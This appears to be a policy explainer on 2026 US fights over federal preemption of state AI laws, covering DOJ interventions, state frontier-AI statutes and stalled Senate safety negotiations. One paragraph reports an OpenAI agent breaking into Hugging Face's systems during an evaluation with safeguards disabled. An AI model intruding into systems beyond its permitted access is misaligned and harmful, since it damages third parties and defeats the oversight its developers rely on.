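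In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's views in a case between other parties, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The White House had said that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, and Minnesota's ban very likely counts as one.

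By November 2026 the Justice Department had a new AI task force with a different emphasis. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

The administration may have had more effect by pressing state lawmakers directly. In early 2026 White House officials pressed Utah lawmakers over a bill on the risks of leading AI labs, and the bill did not pass. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to object, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Officials then asked for changes to Republican bills in Nebraska and Tennessee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some of the people involved described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. Hall had predicted that the order would "send a chill" through state legislatures even if the lawsuits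 failed. This pressure could stop new laws in states where lawmakers were reluctant to oppose Trump, but it did not affect laws already in force.

### The recommendations to Congress

The White House published four pages of recommendations, without bill text, on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", including laws on how companies develop AI, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. "Undue burdens" resembles the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden", which had caused trouble in Cruz's deal with Blackburn.

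Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the plan would also shield AI developers from some lawsuits and avoid creating a new federal regulator. Unlike the moratorium, the plan offered some federal protections in return, on children's safety, electricity costs, free speech and copyright. Lawfare listed Cruz among the plan's influential supporters and expected him to work closely with the White House on legislation. But the order had assigned the drafting to White House officials, and Cruz did not turn the resulting plan into a bill.

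That spring, Democrats rejected this outline, which some accounts describe as a White House-backed bill. Josh Gottheimer, a pro-business Democrat from New Jersey, called the outline a "half-measure" that lacked "key consumer protections", according to Politico's *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026). Ted Lieu of California liked some provisions but would not support overriding the states without federal standards.

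Not every Democrat rejected the plan. Cantwell said it "identifies key areas to address", and neither she nor Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, publicly denounced it. Mark Warner of Virginia was open to a national law that combined preemption with real safeguards, though he doubted that the parties could agree on one soon.

Republicans had done little to win these Democrats over. Scalise told Politico that "we're working right now amongst Republicans", and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said nobody had presented him with a proposal. Obernolte, who had defended the House moratorium in 2025, warned that any bill would need 60 Senate votes "no matter what we do". Even some technology lobbyists thought the December order had made it harder to reach a compromise and pass the kind of law Cruz wanted. The order had not yet preempted any state laws.

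### What the states did

California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Its Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, file summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

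New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for companies. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

After Trump signed his order, the Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315 with almost no opposition. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law builds on those in California and New York and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent".

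The federal government does not appear to have challenged any of these three laws in court. The Justice Department's known interventions, in Colorado and Minnesota, concerned other kinds of AI rules. The order also did not slow the introduction of state bills overall. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators introduced more in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors. States did move to narrower bills, but governors had already vetoed or derailed some broader ones.

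Trump argued in the order that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Three days before signing it, he wrote that companies could not seek "50 Approvals" for each new step, Roll Call reported.

That is a poor description of the three laws above, which mostly require large companies to publish, report, register or undergo audits. The point about start-ups hardly applies to them either, though it is stronger against broader laws such as Colorado's original act. Some of their requirements still overlap. If a large developer discovered an incident on March 1, 2027 that counted under both New York's and California's laws, it would have to tell New York by about March 4 and California by March 16. It could probably reuse most of the report, but the burden would grow if many more states added their own deadlines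 and audits.

State officials reply that they acted because Congress had not. S&P Global (2025) reported that the National Conference of State Legislatures opposes preemption "whether through executive action or legislation" and asks for "partnership" instead. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, worried about a ten-year "lockout" of the officials most willing to enforce rules against technology companies, a prospect he called "genuinely scary", according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

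Many state officials also want federal rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

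## The Senate negotiations of 2026

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without creating any federal rules in return. In 2026, members of both parties sought a trade in which states would lose some of their power over AI and the companies that build it would accept duties under federal law. Cruz took part in the most important of these negotiations, with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The three do not appear to have published a bill before Republicans lost the Senate in November.

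The 60-vote threshold pushed Republicans towards a trade, because Cruz needed Democratic votes and the Democrats most open to preemption wanted federal protections with it. Cantwell's position was typical. The day after Trump signed his December order, she criticized its "overly broad preemption" and in the same statement called for a bipartisan national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). In March she said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard and wanted it to give consumers and businesses "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use", as AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) reported.

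### The House draft and Blackburn's package

Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium in the House, now worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their draft bill, which would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years and require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. The frameworks would have to include information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".

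The draft also had provisions that had little to do with the states. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would write existing federal AI programs into law. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it would extend through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

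The bill's main duty resembles one that California already imposes through Senate Bill 53, so the largest companies would probably have had little new to do. Some states could have lost more. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent audits from 2028. If the bill had become law at the start of 2027, with the three years running from that date, and the courts had treated the audits as a rule on AI development, Illinois could not have enforced them until 2030.

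Trahan said her bill should "just be the start". She liked that it would make the Commerce Department, rather than the national security agencies, responsible for AI safety, "out in the open where the public can see it". One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some Democrats disliked the preemption clause, though House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

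Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the measure by mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). It had thus reached the second of the six stages, further than anything Cruz had written on preemption since the moratorium.

Blackburn's 2026 package proposed a different trade, joining preemption to child safety, much as she had demanded when she abandoned her deal with Cruz the year before. Obernolte and Trahan focused mainly on how companies develop powerful models, whereas Blackburn started from the harm that technology companies do to children. So even Republicans who accepted preemption disagreed about what the federal government should offer in return.

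### The canceled markup

A security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, strengthened the case for federal safety rules. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation for which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards.

Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists new bills that members of Congress introduced in response. Mark Warner's bill, introduced on July 21, would set up a system for testing the most advanced models before companies deploy them. Two days later, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require such models to have a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to use it.

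Cruz had planned a Commerce Committee markup on AI for July, before the Senate's August recess. He canceled it and said he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation, Stan reported. That reason is plausible, since child safety had ended his 2025 deal and progress on it might have removed Blackburn's main objection to preemption. But he may also have lacked an AI bill that Democrats would support, the obstacle he named when reporters asked about a markup in September.

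### What the three senators discussed

Public alarm about AI grew in early September, after Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Coxon warned that many AI developers thought the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

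In the previous Congress, Thune and Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee, and aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on it. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which employs the government's AI safety researchers. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

Most of what is known about the terms comes from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, and Stan's summary of earlier Reuters reporting, the senators were discussing a system that would work roughly as follows:

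1. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. They would have to design their products with that goal.
2. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking such steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.
3. The government could block the release of a model that it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court.
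4. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks posed by AI models.

The senators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a release. Rozen also could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Judges in negligence cases usually ask what a careful person would have done in the same position, but they would have few precedents for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. Early decisions by the commerce secretary could therefore have shaped the standard for years.

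The senators had not published any text when Reuters reported these terms, and they appear not to have published any since. The proposal therefore has not reached the first stage. The wording of the fourth item, which matters most to the states, is unknown.

### How much state law would fall

Even so, the reported bar on state enforcement was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Length | Federal duties in return |
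|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan, 2026 | Laws related to AI development | Three years | Large developers publish safety frameworks |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, 2026 | Laws on certain risks posed by AI models | Not reported | Duty of care, government testing, possible block on release |

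If "certain risks" meant the catastrophic ones Cruz described, many state laws would survive. Tennessee could probably still punish someone who used AI to copy a singer's voice, and Minnesota could keep its ban on apps that make fake nude images. Colorado's rules on discrimination would very likely survive too. All three states had reason to worry about the 2025 moratorium.

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 would be at greater risk of preemption because they apply to large developers of advanced models, the same kind of company the senators wanted to regulate. Of the state AI laws, a federal duty of care would also come closest to replacing these three.

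Suppose a large developer discovered in March 2027 that its newest model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. If the discovery counted as a critical incident under state law, the developer would have to report it to both New York and California.

Under the Senate terms, the two states probably could not enforce their reporting deadlines. The commerce secretary could ask the company for proof of its precautions and send in auditors. The government might also stop the release, which is a stronger power than any in the three state laws.

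But the secretary would have to choose to use this power. If the federal government does nothing about a dangerous model now, California or New York can still enforce its own rules. The trade would remove that backup, so the trade's value to the states would depend on how willing each administration was to act.

### Why the talks stalled

The bill that Gold had expected in mid-September did not appear. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz told them there was still no bipartisan agreement, so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck" (the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress), and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

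The senators' main disagreement, according to Stan, was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Some Republicans wanted the industry to have a larger role. Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium in 2025, thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then write some of the results into law.

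This disagreement affected the rest of the bill. A duty to take reasonable steps means little if the government cannot check whether a company has taken them. If only the developer tested a model, the commerce secretary would have to rely on the developer's evidence when deciding whether to block it.

Cantwell was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, though she had given the senators feedback. She opposed a light-touch approach, and preemption if the federal standard was too weak. On September 15 she told the Senate that the country needed "strong federal standards" along with "independent testing and real safeguards". Cruz did not need her vote in his committee, where Republicans had the majority. On the floor he needed at least seven Democrats, who would have been hard to find if the committee's senior Democrat objected.

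In a letter, safety groups urged that states remain free to go further than federal law, which would have changed the trade more fundamentally. Lawyers call this kind of federal standard a floor, because states can add to it but cannot go below it. Illinois, for instance, could keep its audits on top of the federal duty of care. The senators were discussing something closer to a ceiling, at least for the risks their bill would cover. A floor would protect the public if the federal standard proved weak, but companies would still face the differing state rules that Cruz had been trying to end since 2025.

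Trump was an obstacle to any version with new federal duties. He called the fears about AI a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had enough power over AI companies, which Rozen took to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules. This left Cruz in a difficult position because Trump wanted Congress to preempt state laws, but Democrats would vote for that only in exchange for duties that Trump opposed. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of both chambers.

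House Speaker Mike Johnson was no more helpful, saying AI companies could "self-regulate" and slow down if they wanted to. At the end of September, after Trump met AI executives at the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Time was also short. Thune thought his bill with Klobuchar was the "right approach" but was unsure it would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said it would be "impossible" to pass an AI bill before the election, and probably in the lame-duck session too. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a smaller bill requiring a company-controlled kill switch.

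Senators who wanted federal safety rules had other bills to support. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". He had opposed overriding the states in 2025, so a testing bill may have appealed to him more than a deal involving state laws.

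### Cruz's objections on the floor

Cruz objected on the Senate floor to Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board on September 29 and to Blackburn's bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, on September 30. His objections ruled out unanimous consent. The sponsors could still seek an ordinary vote, but that takes floor time, and the Senate had little left before the election.

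Neither objection directly affected state law, but both affected the bargaining over it, whatever Cruz's reasons. Democrats had an incentive to accept some preemption because they might get federal safety rules in return. Each safety rule that passed on its own would have weakened that incentive.

### After the election

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on November 3, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. They will hold 56 Senate seats when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Republicans remain in charge until then, so Cruz can still call the lame-duck markup he mentioned in September. As of early December, there is no sign that he has held one.

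Cruz would still need Democratic votes on the floor, and Democrats now have good reason to wait, because in January they will control the committees and can write the first draft themselves. Preemption could also be attached to the annual defense bill, but if Rogers applied the same test as in 2025, Cantwell could again say no.

Cruz will lose the chairmanship in January, and with it the power to schedule markups. Jenner & Block's lawyers say the majority party usually gives seniority the most weight when choosing chairs. That makes Cantwell the likely successor, but Democrats have not confirmed her. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026), published on December 3, names the party's leaders but no committee chairs.

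Two of those leaders, Schatz as whip and Warner as conference vice chair, had been open to preemption if federal rules came with it. Still, the numbers will be much worse for Cruz. Even if all 44 Republicans supported a preemption bill, he would need 16 Democrats to reach 60 votes.

Democrats will also need Republican support, because a party-line safety bill would fall four votes short of 60 and Trump would still have to sign it. Republicans could ask for preemption in return, which would revive the trade that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar had been discussing.

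The Democrats' early plans focus on the federal half of that trade. Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote to the candidates for majority leader on November 19 asking for a "day-one plan". In the letter, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he called for independent evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested a special Senate committee on AI and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. He did not mention preempting state laws.
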